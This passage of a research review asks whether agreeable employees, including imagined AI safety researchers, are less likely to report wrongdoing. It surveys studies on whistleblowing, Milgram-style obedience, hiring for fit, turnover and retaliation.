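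Suppose a company has 100 agreeable and 100 disagreeable employees, and 20 of the agreeable employees and 40 of the disagreeable ones believe they have seen wrongdoing. If half of the 20 and half of the 40 report it, there are 10 agreeable whistleblowers and 20 disagreeable ones. A researcher who asked only who had blown the whistle would find that disagreeable employees were twice as likely to have done so, even though both groups were equally likely to report wrongdoing they believed they had seen.

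If the same pattern held among AI safety researchers, whom none of these studies included, the danger would arise before the decision to report. An agreeable researcher might be more inclined to see a false test result published by her company as an honest mistake, and so not report it. If she recognised it as wrongdoing, she would be about as likely as anyone else to report it.

This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, HEXACO agreeableness is mostly about patience and temper, so these results are weak evidence about kindness. Bartuli and colleagues measured altruism, which is closer to kindness, and employees who reported scored slightly higher on it (3.77 against 3.61), but the difference could be due to chance. The ten who reported immediately had the highest average, 3.9. Second, neither the scenario nor the staged experiment involved friends. Fischer suggests testing agreeableness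 again in a study where the wrongdoer is someone close to the participant, which is when an agreeable person should find reporting hardest.

### Outgoing and proactive people

The clearest result of the Norwegian survey by Bjørkelo and colleagues was that extraversion correlated with whistleblowing, at 0.26. If 100 of 200 employees blew the whistle, and half of the 200 were outgoing and half reserved, a correlation of this size would mean that 63 of the whistleblowers were outgoing and 37 were reserved. Whistleblowers also described themselves as more domineering toward others.

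HEXACO extraversion shows much smaller differences in Fischer's table, and he suggests that the two questionnaires divide up boldness differently. The Big Five treats boldness and self-assurance largely as extraversion, while HEXACO counts some of this as low emotionality. The Norwegian definition may also have favoured outgoing people, because it covered only those who had reported openly and so excluded, for example, a shy employee who had sent the auditors an anonymous letter.

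Miceli, Near and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Employee Reactions to Organizational Wrongdoing*, found a correlation of 0.25 between whistleblowing and proactive personality. This is almost the same as for extraversion, and it fits the finding that initiative is the trait that best predicts everyday voice.

### What people say they would do

The six HEXACO traits together accounted for 3% of the variance in whether people in the scenario study said they would report, and about 15% of the variance in whether people in the recall study said they had. Fischer suggests that differences in the studies' participants and wording could by themselves produce such a gap. Alternatively, personality may have a small effect at each phase of a real decision, and these effects may add up. A conscientious employee might take a practice slightly more seriously, feel slightly more responsible for it, and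 so be much more likely to report it. Participants in the scenario study skip most of these phases because they read a clear account of the problem and then answer yes or no.

The 15% is probably too high. In a sample of about 200 people, six traits with no effect would typically appear to account for about 4% of the variance by chance. People who think of themselves as dutiful may also remember their conduct as more dutiful than it was. But even a somewhat lower figure would count against Near and Miceli's suggestion in 1996 that whistleblowers are basically employees who are "in the wrong place at the wrong time".

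Other evidence confirms that scenarios are a poor guide to behaviour. *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a meta-analysis (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), found that different things predict intending to blow the whistle and actually doing it. Many of these predictors were more closely linked to intentions than to actions. Fischer found the opposite for personality traits, which the meta-analysis did not cover. The very few studies that measured both intentions and actions suggested that the two were unrelated.

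In *On the Appropriateness of Research Design*, Bjørkelo and Bye found 40 studies that cited the meta-analysis, none of which had examined the link between intending to report and actually reporting.

Bjørkelo and Bye argue that the gap between scenario studies and surveys of real cases comes partly from when researchers measure a possible influence on the decision to report. Scenario studies usually measure it before the participant decides. Surveys of real cases measure it after the employee has reported or stayed silent, and what happened next may have changed her answer.

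For example, the meta-analysis found that the threat of retaliation made people less likely to say they would report wrongdoing, but had no link with whether they had actually reported it. One of the studies behind this result, Miceli and Near (1984), asked US federal employees how confident they were that they would not suffer for reporting. Employees who had reported outside their agency were the least confident, followed by those who had seen wrongdoing and stayed silent, those who had reported internally, and those who had seen nothing. The external whistleblowers may have felt safe until they reported and learned otherwise, so we can't conclude from this that fear doesn't deter people.

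This objection applies less to personality because traits change slowly. Reporting wrongdoing is unlikely to make a shy person outgoing, though Bjørkelo and Bye think a stressful conflict might exaggerate existing traits.

Fear may also affect where people would take a report. Odri, Volarov and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Whistleblowing Intention*, surveyed 220 adults in Serbia, recruited mostly through social media. Those who feared retaliation were less willing to report wrongdoing inside their organisation but more willing to report it outside. Perhaps people who distrust their employer would rather go to someone the employer doesn't control. People who believed that success at work depends on their own actions were more willing to report both inside and outside. The survey measured intentions, which may not carry over to behaviour.

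The two kinds of evidence also differ on how often people report outside their organization. In the hospital scenario, about a third of those who would report said they would do so externally, whereas nearly all the public-interest whistleblowers in the Australian survey had first gone to someone inside their agency. So a company would learn little by asking job candidates whether they would report a falsified safety test, because nearly all would probably say yes and many might be wrong about how they would report it.

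### Age, tenure and rank

Bartuli and colleagues summarise several reviews and surveys, which give contradictory evidence on whether facts in a personnel file can predict who will report. Near and Miceli concluded in 1996 that whistleblowers tend to be older, male and better educated. But some of the studies in Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis suggest that women are more likely to report, and Cassematis and Wortley (2013) found no demographic difference between whistleblowers and silent observers. Findings on tenure (how long someone has worked for an employer) are just as mixed.

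One reason may be that age, tenure and rank each have opposing effects. A senior researcher who has been at a company for years knows whom to tell and is harder to ignore. But she also has more to lose, and she may have approved the faulty test she would be reporting. The balance of these effects could easily differ between workplaces, so the average effect across many of them would be near zero.

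Features of the situation looked more promising in the meta-analysis, where people were more likely to report if the wrongdoing was serious, the evidence was strong and the organisation's climate favoured reporting. But Bartuli and colleagues note that, of these influences, only an ethical climate has a positive effect on actual whistleblowing, and that effect is small. It seems that nobody can yet predict very well who will report, from either the person or the circumstances.

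### Fairness and loyalty

Reviews have found inconsistent links between moral values and whistleblowing. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) offer an explanation in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*. Reporting a colleague is fair to the people she has harmed but disloyal to her, and a moral person may care about both fairness and loyalty. Whether someone reports should therefore depend on how much they value fairness relative to loyalty.

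Five studies tested whether the value people place on fairness relative to loyalty affects their willingness to report unethical behaviour. In the first, people who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report. Other studies assigned participants at random to think about fairness or loyalty, and this also affected their willingness. Because of the random assignment, these experiments are better evidence about causes than a correlation with a trait.

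The stakes were low, however. In one of the studies, online workers saw careless work by another participant and could recommend that the researchers block that person from future studies. Fischer doubts that this counts as whistleblowing, because careless work is hardly immoral and recommending a block looks more like punishment. Waytz and colleagues wrote in a newspaper article that a five-minute writing task would not cause government contractors to leak confidential information, but they thought organisations could encourage reporting by stressing fairness in their codes of ethics or by presenting reporting as loyalty to a greater good.

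Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers also have to choose between different loyalties, which casts some doubt on the simple contrast between fairness and loyalty. A safety researcher might feel loyal to the colleague who ran a faulty test, to her company and to the people who will use its product. Loyalty will keep her quiet if she thinks mainly of her colleague, but give her a reason to report if she thinks mainly of the users. Their research suggests that whom people think of depends partly on how abstractly they see the situation, and that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to could make it easier for them to speak up.

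A group can benefit from having someone who is willing to report wrongdoing and still treat that person badly. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) review experiments in which people became more cooperative and less selfish when members of their group could blow the whistle. In other experiments, people who had taken part in something morally questionable disparaged those who objected to it. Loyalty to colleagues is therefore partly self-protection, and a researcher who stays quiet about a colleague's false result may do so as much from fear as from affection.

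In *The Power of Moral Concerns in Predicting Whistleblowing Decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) moved from experiments to a survey of more than 40,000 US federal employees. It asked whether they had seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in their agency, and whom they had told. According to Fischer, employees were more likely to report internally than externally if they thought their organisation was fair and knew more about the reporting procedures. The sample is about 200 times as large as the group of witnesses in Fischer's own recall study, but only some of the federal employees had seen anything to report.

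Fairness here means how fair the employee thinks her employer is, whereas in the experiments it meant how much a person valued fairness. The timing problem also applies, because an employee may have decided that her agency was unfair only after her internal report got her into trouble. But if the link is causal, it matters to any organisation that would rather learn of problems from its staff than from a newspaper. An employer can do more about how fairly it treats people, and whether they know where to take a concern, than about how patient or conscientious they are.

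## Do agreeable people give way to authority?

Most people in the whistleblowing studies decided whether to report without anyone there telling them what to do. A safety researcher who has warned her manager about a faulty test may be in a harder position, because the manager can tell her in person to sign off the result anyway. The most direct reason to fear a team of agreeable people is that they would obey. The main evidence for this comes from a French television studio, where volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks.

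### A game show with electric shocks

The show copied an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. He instructed them to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, each stronger than the last. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* reports that in the best-known version, 65% of volunteers went on to the maximum of 450 volts, although they could hear the actor protesting.

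Milgram also ran many variations. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. Obedience depended a good deal on the situation, including how far away the experimenter was, but volunteers in the same situation still behaved differently. Milgram was certain that personality was part of the reason, but admitted that he hadn't found the connection.

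Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, used the television version to look for an answer. The participants were 76 adults from the Paris area who thought they were testing a new game. Each read 27 questions to a contestant, played by an actor, who got 24 wrong. The shocks rose in steps of 20 volts to 460. From 80 volts on, participants heard recorded grunts, then screams and pleas to stop, then silence after 420 volts. If they hesitated, the host, a weather presenter on national television, urged them on with up to five set phrases, including "we are taking all responsibility for this".

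In the standard version, 81% of the 32 participants went to the end. When the host left the stage early in the game, two out of seven did. The researchers left those seven out of the personality study, since they had no authority to obey, and telephoned the others about eight months later. The callers said they were doing an opinion poll, and 66 people agreed to describe themselves using a list of 40 adjectives.

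More agreeable people had given stronger shocks (a correlation of 0.26), and so had more conscientious people (0.34). Extraversion, neuroticism and openness were almost unrelated to shock strength. The correlation with agreeableness is as strong as the one between extraversion and whistleblowing in the Norwegian survey, and would mean that 63 agreeable people obey for every 37 disagreeable ones.

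Those numbers are very uncertain. With so few participants, the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 0.47, so the split could be as even as 52 to 48 or as uneven as 74 to 26. Most participants obeyed to the end. Judging by the rates in each version, only about 16 stopped early, so the correlation depends heavily on how those few described themselves. The researchers did have reasons to expect a link with these two traits in particular. For example, one Big Five questionnaire counts compliance, a readiness to give way to others, as part of agreeableness.

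Another weakness is that the study measured personality after the experiment, when someone who had defied the host might have come to think of herself as difficult. Bègue and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much after eight months, but they can't rule it out.

### Attitudes to authority

Few researchers have checked the result. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reviews the traits that might affect obedience and cites a single study for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Similar experiments with students have not produced the same pattern. Among 39 American undergraduates, agreeableness had no clear link with obedience, and the more conscientious students were more reluctant to obey. In *Neuroticism and Negative Affect Influence the Reluctance to Engage in Destructive Obedience*, Zeigler-Hill, Southard and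 colleagues (2013) had 33 students give blasts of noise instead of shocks. The most reluctant students were normally calm but felt worst during the session. In Bocchiaro's experiment, which staged wrongdoing, no HEXACO trait distinguished the whistleblowers from those who obeyed. All these samples were too small to show that agreeableness has no effect.

A larger experiment suggests that people's attitude to authority matters. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, recruited 180 volunteers in pairs, who took turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks. Orders came through headphones, 64 to give a shock and 32 not to. Volunteers who attached more value to authority refused fewer of the orders to shock (r = -0.26). This correlation is as strong as the one with agreeableness in the game show, and the sample was nearly three times the size.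 Caspar did not measure agreeableness, so the two traits can't be compared directly. But perhaps some agreeable people obey out of deference, which a kind person may or may not have.

Small changes to the situation mattered too. Volunteers refused 43% of the orders when they had no reason to obey, and 20% when Caspar gave them a scientific purpose. They refused 45% when they earned nothing by giving shocks, and 25% when they earned five cents for each one. A manager who wants a researcher to sign off on a doubtful result can usually offer her a good reason and a larger reward.

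### Why would conscientious people obey?

The link with conscientiousness is more puzzling. Conscientious employees tend to speak up more, and conscientiousness was the most consistent predictor of whistleblowing in Fischer's comparison, yet conscientious people were also more willing to give a stranger electric shocks on a game show. The game show result may be due to chance, as the opposite result among the 39 undergraduates suggests. If conscientious people really are more likely both to speak up and to give the shocks, there are at least three ways to reconcile the findings.

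Conscientious people may be doing their duty in both cases, but to different people. In the studio, the host, the rules of the game and the participant's own agreement to take part were all reasons to go on, and the contestant's screams were the only reason to stop. An employee who reports fraud usually has a law or a company policy on her side. Some indirect evidence suggests that circumstances influence how dutiful people act. In one of two laboratory experiments in *The dark side of bright traits*, cues that stressed quality strengthened the link between people's sense of duty and the quality of work they did beyond what the task required. That experiment involved ordinary work, though, and nobody told the participants to hurt anyone.

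Another possibility is that conscientiousness mixes two things, a sense of duty and a drive to achieve. *The two faces of conscientiousness* (Moon, 2001) proposed that duty is directed towards other people and achievement towards oneself. When 360 people decided whether to continue a failing course of action, the two had opposite effects, which a single conscientiousness score would hide. *Me or We?* (Moon, Kamdar and colleagues) also found opposite effects in two samples of employees. Dutiful employees were more likely to take charge of improving how work was done, and achievement-driven employees were less likely to. In the game show, the pair could win only by getting through all 27 questions, so a participant who hated to leave a task unfinished had a reason to continue. The adjective list gave each person only one score for conscientiousness, so we can't tell whether obedience was related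 to duty or to the drive to achieve.

Or it may depend on who feels responsible for the harm. The host offered to take full responsibility, and a conscientious participant who accepted this could concentrate on doing her own part properly. The more responsible Caspar's volunteers felt, the more orders they refused (r = 0.30). But Caspar asked them about this only afterwards, when those who had given many shocks had a motive to play down their responsibility.

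Grzyb and Dolinski tried to change this feeling directly. In a shortened Milgram experiment with 80 people in Poland, half of the participants taught the learner the material before testing him, which should have made them feel partly to blame for his mistakes. Nine of these 40 refused to go on to the last switch, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. This difference could be due to chance. But the experimenter also had to urge participants on more often if they had taught the learner, and that difference was statistically reliable.

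None of these experiments shows whether *conscientious* people respond to such changes. Testing this would require measuring conscientiousness beforehand and then varying what duty required, for example by giving some participants a written safety rule that contradicts the order. If conscientious people follow whichever duty is clearest, a safety team's written rule that nobody may sign off a test they doubt could make the researchers who were most likely to obey the most likely to refuse.

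### Compassion and politeness

Psychologists similarly divide agreeableness, one of the Big Five traits, into compassion, which is emotional concern for others, and politeness, which is respecting others and refraining from aggression and rule-breaking. Politeness in this sense also includes not taking advantage of people.

Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, measured politeness and compassion, the two halves of agreeableness, in 340 people. The two correlated at 0.54, so compassionate people are usually polite, but there are many exceptions. The participants then played games for points. In one, each divided ten points between herself and a partner. Polite people gave more away (r = 0.20), while compassion made no difference after controlling for politeness.

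The results were different when someone else was the victim. Half of the participants saw how another player had divided points with a powerless recipient, and could spend up to five of their own points to compensate that recipient. Compassionate people spent more (0.27), while the link with politeness was much weaker (0.11) and could be due to chance. It seems that polite people treat others fairly themselves, while compassionate people are more inclined to help when a third party has been treated unfairly. The users of a faulty AI model would be third parties of this kind, though none of the participants had anything to do with AI.

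The rest of the participants could spend their points on punishing the unfair player instead. Neither compassion (0.14) nor politeness (-0.01) was clearly linked to doing so. Telling a manager that a launch must wait is more like confronting the offender than compensating a victim, which offends nobody, and these results give little reason to think that compassion makes people confront an offender. The game was also anonymous, and nobody was in charge. In Caspar's experiment, which did have someone in charge, the empathy questionnaire did not clearly predict who refused.

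Politeness could explain why agreeable people obey. Milgram noticed that volunteers dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off in front of the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of his variations in which about 55% of volunteers went to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with about 11% when it did not. If compassion has the opposite effect, the overall correlation of 0.26 understates how much politeness matters, but Bègue and colleagues did not score politeness and compassion separately. If this explanation is right, a polite researcher who can't say no to her manager's face might manage it in writing.

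A safety team wouldn't necessarily be better off with colder people, because some people do harm without any orders. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, some volunteers took the role of a commander, who could freely decide whether to have an intermediary shock a victim. In an exploratory analysis, commanders with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, ordered more shocks (r = 0.37). An employer who avoided agreeable candidates because they might obey could end up with more people who have these traits.

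### Autistic employees and bystanders

People can also give way without being ordered to. In the bystander effect, for example, they do less about a problem because others have seen it too. Lorne Hartman of York University in Toronto and his colleagues wondered whether autistic people are less prone to this effect, because earlier research had found them less influenced by what others think and do. Dolan (2023) describes their study and interviews Hartman in *Autistic employees more likely to speak up about workplace issues, study finds*.

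The researchers gave 33 autistic and 34 non-autistic employees seven short descriptions of problems at work, ranging from inefficiency to serious misconduct, with between one and ten other people present. Participants rated how likely they were to act. The autistic employees said they were more likely to speak up, and were less likely to say that the presence of others had affected their decision. But when they decided not to act, they were more willing than the non-autistic employees to admit that the people around them had influenced them.

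*An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* (Hartman and Hartman, 2024) measured moral disengagement, the habit of excusing unethical behaviour, for example by saying that everyone else does it. Autistic employees averaged 1.4 on a five-point scale and non-autistic employees 1.9. In both groups, people who made more excuses said they were less likely to intervene. The groups were exactly the same size as in the first study, so they were probably the same people, and the second paper is not independent confirmation of the first.

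York University's *People with autism less likely to succumb to bystander effect* (2023) announced that autistic people are less likely to stay silent in the face of gross misconduct. Like the hospital scenario, the study only asked people what they would do, so it can't show that. The autistic employees were also older than the others (36 on average, compared with 23) and more often women (70%, compared with 47%). The researchers tried to correct for both differences, but a 36-year-old may be more confident about raising a problem than someone in her first job. Hartman called the study preliminary and partly a pilot for the questionnaire.

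Being less affected by bystanders does not mean being less obedient. In *Compliance in autism*, Chandler, Russell and Maras compared 26 autistic with 26 non-autistic adults, using a questionnaire about going along with others and a test of their responses to actual requests. *Identification and support of autistic individuals within the UK Criminal Justice System* reports that the autistic adults described themselves as more compliant and agreed more readily when the interviewer asked them to give up more of their time for free. An earlier comparison found no difference in compliance. Chandler and colleagues point out that autistic people are more likely to have been bullied and to be anxious, both of which predict compliance.

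So an autistic researcher might speak up when five colleagues stay silent and still find it hard to refuse her manager, or she might find both easy. An employer can't predict which from her diagnosis, and hiring autistic people in the expectation that they will object would mean relying on what 33 autistic people said they would do. It could also leave autistic employees to take risks that their colleagues avoid. Hartman and Hartman call for research into how organisations can protect autistic employees who raise concerns.

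## Do employers select for agreeable people, and do those who object leave?

A safety team can fill up with agreeable people without anyone planning it. In 1987, the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model, in which people apply to places where they expect to fit in, employers choose applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. If all three steps favour agreeable people over blunt ones, the team's members should become more alike over time.

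Under the model, a company founded by people who love an argument could attract, hire and keep others like them, so companies wouldn't necessarily become more agreeable. Whether employers lose the people who would object depends on which kind of person each step favours, and on whether employers are reacting to someone's temperament or to an objection she has made. None of the research on these questions comes from AI companies.

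### How alike colleagues are

In *Personality and organizations* (1998), Schneider, Smith and colleagues tested the model on about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations across US industry. Managers in the same organisation had more similar personalities than chance would explain. Part of the similarity came from their industry, but managers' personalities also differed between organisations in the same industry.

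The differences may have been small. With about 90 managers per organisation, Schneider and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect even if the organisation accounted for only 1% of the variation in a trait. In that case, about two-thirds of the organisations would have averages within a tenth of a standard deviation of the overall average, a difference nobody would notice in a meeting. The study used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which has no agreeableness scale, so the result can't show whether any of the organisations had filled up with agreeable people.

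Giberson, Resick and Dickson (2005), in *Embedding Leader Characteristics*, replicated the finding. They also examined whether the typical personality and values of an organisation's members are related to those of its top leaders, as one would expect if leaders hire people like themselves.

Some of the similarity has more to do with occupation than with the employer. *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* (Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues) compared 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations, and found that people in the same occupation had similar personalities, as did people in the same organisation. A team of accountants may be careful because accountancy attracts careful people.

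Studies of who leaves have given mixed results. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998), in *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, studied 681 people in five organisations. For several traits, the link with wanting to leave depended on the organisation and the occupation. This supports Schneider's idea that someone who fits poorly in one workplace may fit well in another, and counts against the idea that every employer drives out the same type. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no support for the idea that departures make the remaining staff more alike, and called for a clearer account of what people are supposed to fit.

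There is even less evidence on who applies. One hint comes from Fischer's recall study, in which employees who had never seen wrongdoing at work averaged 3.73 on honesty-humility and those who had seen some averaged 3.56. The difference was small, and it could be due to chance once he held the other five traits constant. Honest people may choose honest employers, as Schneider's model would predict. But Fischer points out that honest people also tend to trust others, so they may not look for wrongdoing. If honest people do avoid dubious employers, those employers will have fewer people inclined to report wrongdoing.

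### What interviewers want

Employers say fairly openly that they want agreeable people. *Which Personality Attributes Are Most Important in the Workplace?* (Sackett and Walmsley, 2014) drew much of its evidence from structured job interviews, in which employers decide in advance what they will assess. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Which Personality Traits Are Most Important to Employers?*, conscientiousness was by far the trait interviewers most often looked for, and agreeableness came second. Sackett and Walmsley also examined US Department of Labor data on what more than a thousand jobs require, and found that conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability mattered in a wide variety of them, from construction to health care.

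The Association describes agreeableness here as being "cooperative, flexible and tolerant". An interviewer who gives a candidate high marks for this could be rewarding her kindness or her readiness to give way. Most candidates try to be pleasant in an interview, so interviewers may also have trouble telling who is actually agreeable. Sackett and Walmsley's evidence shows what employers look for, but not how much more agreeable their new employees are than the applicants they rejected.

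Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, studied how interviewers choose between candidates. She interviewed 120 people who hired graduates for leading American investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, and spent nine months in the recruiting department of one firm. She could not watch the job interviews there, but she heard the interviewers discuss the candidates afterwards. She had planned to study gender, but changed her subject when she noticed how often employers judged candidates by how similar the candidates were to them.

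More than half of these employers said that "fit" mattered most in an interview, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. By fit they mostly meant hobbies, background and manner, not how someone liked to work. About four-fifths used some version of what they called the airplane test, in which interviewers consider whether they would enjoy being stuck in an airport with the candidate. They said they worked nights and weekends together and wanted colleagues who could be friends. They also hoped that people who fitted in would stay longer, since most new employees left within four years.

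Agreeable people probably do well on the airplane test, but firms differed in what they found congenial. Rivera showed some employers an invented CV for a candidate called Blake, who played lacrosse and squash and rowed. A recruiter at a firm that thought of itself as "scrappy" rejected him because her colleagues were "more rough and tumble". A recruiter at a more genteel bank picked him because he would get on with people on the trading floor. At the firm where Rivera did her fieldwork, one candidate was articulate and did well on a business problem, but a manager argued against him because he seemed too intellectual, and the firm did not invite him back.

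These employers were selecting people like themselves, which in a combative firm could mean selecting people who enjoy a fight. Rivera did not measure personality, and she chose elite firms partly because their applicants had such similar qualifications that culture was likely to matter more. An employer that needs a rare technical skill may not be able to reject people for not playing squash. Still, her findings show how an interviewer could reject a likely objector for reasons unrelated to objecting. An interviewer who is uncomfortable with a candidate's manner can write "not a fit" without examining why.

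### The case for hiring agreeable people

Employers have good reasons to want agreeable employees. Wilmot and Ones's review, *Agreeableness and Its Consequences*, combined 142 meta-analyses covering about 3,900 studies and 1.9 million people. The University of Arkansas' press summary, *Study*, reports that agreeableness had a desirable effect on 93% of the 275 variables Wilmot and Ones examined, which ranged from mental health to performance at work. The effects were often modest. Wilmot said in a podcast interview, *Episode 168* (Waller, 2022), that only about a third of the variables had an effect larger than 0.2.

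Wilmot and Ones grouped the larger effects into eight themes. Agreeable people want to grow and to help others, they are content, and they invest in their relationships. They cooperate well, put effort into their work, respect rules and settle into institutions. They are also less interested in results, so they set fewer goals for themselves and produce less individual output.

Several of these traits would be useful on a safety team. A researcher who respects rules is less likely to skip a test, and one who cares about her colleagues' goals is easier to work with under pressure. Others could be a problem. Agreeable people tend to rate other people's performance leniently, so an agreeable reviewer might approve a colleague's weak test. Wilmot also thinks their contentment could lead them to rationalise something difficult, which might help explain why agreeable employees in Fischer's recall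 study remembered less wrongdoing.

How well agreeableness predicts job performance depends on what counts as performance. Sackett and Walmsley considered how well people did their assigned work, how often they did more than it required, and how often they did harm, for example by breaking rules. Agreeableness was the second-best predictor overall. But Walton College's *How Personality and Occupation Interact* describes an analysis of 539 studies and nearly 90,000 workers in which, of the Big Five traits, agreeableness and openness had the weakest average links with job performance. Agreeable people probably look better when an employer also counts helpfulness and good conduct. Wilmot said that agreeableness predicts performance well in health care and poorly in management and sales, but his examples did not include AI safety research.

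He also said that teams of agreeable people tend to work better than teams that mix agreeable and disagreeable members. This gives a manager whose team is already agreeable a reason to turn down a disagreeable applicant, even if she is the best researcher who applied. If the manager reasons this way for every opening, the team will become very uniform, though each decision looked sensible. But a team that works well together can still fail to notice faults in its work, such as a test that doesn't work.

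### Disagreeable people earn more

Judge, Livingston and Hurst (2012), in *Do nice guys—and gals—really finish last?*, found that agreeable people earned less, especially if they were men. If employers simply preferred agreeable people, one would expect them to earn more. According to Fradera (2012), in *The truth about nice guys, mean girls, and pay*, the result was similar in all three data sets used, each covering between 500 and 2,000 adults, although the personality questionnaires differed.

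The size of the pay gap between more and less agreeable people depends on which people are compared. Metro's *Study nice guys really do finish last* reported that less agreeable men earned 18% more than agreeable ones, or $9,972 a year. The Mendoza School of Business reported a difference of $19,241 between the most and least agreeable men in a sample of 1,692 people, after accounting for the kinds of jobs they had. The gap was much smaller for women.

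Judge and colleagues could not fully explain why disagreeable people earn more. They did not find that disagreeable people had moved into more complex or higher-status jobs. Disagreeable people cared more about money and may bargain harder for it. Wilmot likewise suspects that agreeable people avoid difficult conversations about their own pay. Managers may also take warmth as a sign of incompetence.

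Judge and colleagues asked 480 students to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a management fast track, to check that being disagreeable leads to rewards rather than the reverse. The candidates differed only in a few words about how agreeable they were, and the students tended to prefer the disagreeable ones, particularly when the candidates were men. One contrast was between "modest" and "immodest", so the students may have rewarded self-promotion more than a willingness to disagree.

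These results make it less likely that employers screen out disagreeable people at every stage. Someone who gets past the interview despite a sharp manner may do well, and higher pay is a reason to stay. But the results don't show that employers reward people for raising concerns. An employee who argues for a larger bonus is arguing for himself, and his manager can settle the matter with money. If he argues for delaying a launch, his manager may have to give up something that matters much more to the company. In the research on voice, employees who gave more warnings tended to get lower performance ratings.

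### Who stays

Agreeable people are less likely to leave their jobs. Ryan Zimmerman's 2008 meta-analysis of 86 studies of personality and turnover found that agreeableness was the trait that best predicted whether people actually quit, though emotional stability best predicted whether they intended to. In Management Issues' *Weeding out the quitters*, Zimmerman said that agreeable people go along with things and care what others think. He advised employers to hire agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable people to reduce turnover.

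This is reasonable advice for most employers, since replacing people is expensive. But people fear that an agreeable safety researcher will go with the flow. An employer who follows the advice might keep some people who would otherwise have left in protest, and whose departure would at least have told managers that something was wrong.

Disagreeable people may leave because they quarrel with colleagues, find better-paid work or care less about letting their team down, so a high departure rate among them doesn't show that they leave because they objected to something. Fischer lists leaving as a common response to unethical conduct, along with refusing to take part and raising the matter with colleagues or supervisors. We can't tell from Zimmerman's result how many of the people who left had first tried to change something.

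### What happens to people who object

Retaliation is more directly relevant, because an employer can only retaliate against someone who has already spoken up. In Fischer's recall study, 61 of the 90 whistleblowers who answered had experienced at least one of the 15 forms of retaliation he listed.

The most common form was withholding relevant information, which colleagues or managers had done to 34% of those who reported. Insults or intimidation came next, at 30%, while 27% said co-workers had stopped socialising with them and 26% said co-workers had pressed them to drop the complaint. Formal penalties were somewhat less common. Managers gave 23% a poor appraisal, denied 18% a promotion and moved 8% to a different job with worse duties.

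Withholding information does particular damage on a safety team. Suppose a researcher reports that her company has published a false test result, and her colleagues stop sending her new results. She keeps her job, and the company can still say it employs her to look for faults, but she won't see the next false result and so can't report it.

Fischer expected agreeable people to report less retaliation, because a lenient person might not see a poor appraisal as revenge. He found no clear link. Each extra point of agreeableness went with about 11% fewer forms of retaliation, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% fewer to 8% more. Even that range is probably too narrow, because retaliation varied more from person to person than Fischer's method assumes. The method treats forms of retaliation as independent of one another. Given an average of three per person, that would mean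 only four or five of the 90 people experienced none, but 29 did.

Temperament may still make a difference. An agreeable researcher may put her warning more tactfully and cause less offence, or her colleagues may be more shocked to hear it from her. But the data do not show that it is mainly difficult people who face retaliation, although an employer might prefer to think so.

Estimates of how common retaliation is vary widely. The table includes Fischer's own result and two that Fischer cites, from a survey of Norwegian employees and a study of people who had called a confidential advice line. It also includes the Australian survey of public employees, two figures for the United States from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), and one for employees around the world from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2023).

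| People who had reported wrongdoing | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 Norwegian employees | Retaliation from management | 8% |
| 1,000 callers to an advice line | Dismissal | About 8% |
| Australian public-interest whistleblowers | Bad treatment by managers or co-workers | 22% |
| US employees, 2013 | Retaliation, as the employee saw it | 22% |
| US employees, 2018 report | Retaliation, as the employee saw it | 44% |
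| Employees worldwide, 2023 report | Retaliation, as the employee saw it | 46% |
| 90 members of a German online panel | Any of 15 listed acts | 68% |

Much of this variation comes from differences in the questions. People who think of retaliation as something their boss does will not count a colleague who stops having lunch with them, but they may tick that box if a list includes it. People who call an advice line may already be in trouble, so 8% probably overestimates the share of all whistleblowers who lose their jobs. The Initiative announced in 2018 that retaliation had doubled "in the last two years", although its comparison figure was from 2013. It has since changed its questions, so its recent worldwide figures can't be compared with those from before 2020.

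Some retaliation continues after an employee leaves. Pav Gill, a former employee of the German financial company Wirecard, worked with his mother to give the *Financial Times* documents about its false accounts. The company eventually admitted that €1.9 billion was missing. Gill said Wirecard had tried to destroy him, and he suspected it of giving him bad references to stop him getting another job. A single case can't show how often this happens, but people deciding whether to speak up are more likely to have heard of a case like Gill's than of any survey.

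Retaliation can also silence people who have never reported anything. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), which covers 42 countries, describes workplaces where people doubt that their reports will stay confidential and stay silent for fear of retaliation. A manager who punishes one researcher may therefore stop getting warnings from everyone who heard about it, including agreeable colleagues who would have been willing to speak up before.

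### Temperament or objecting

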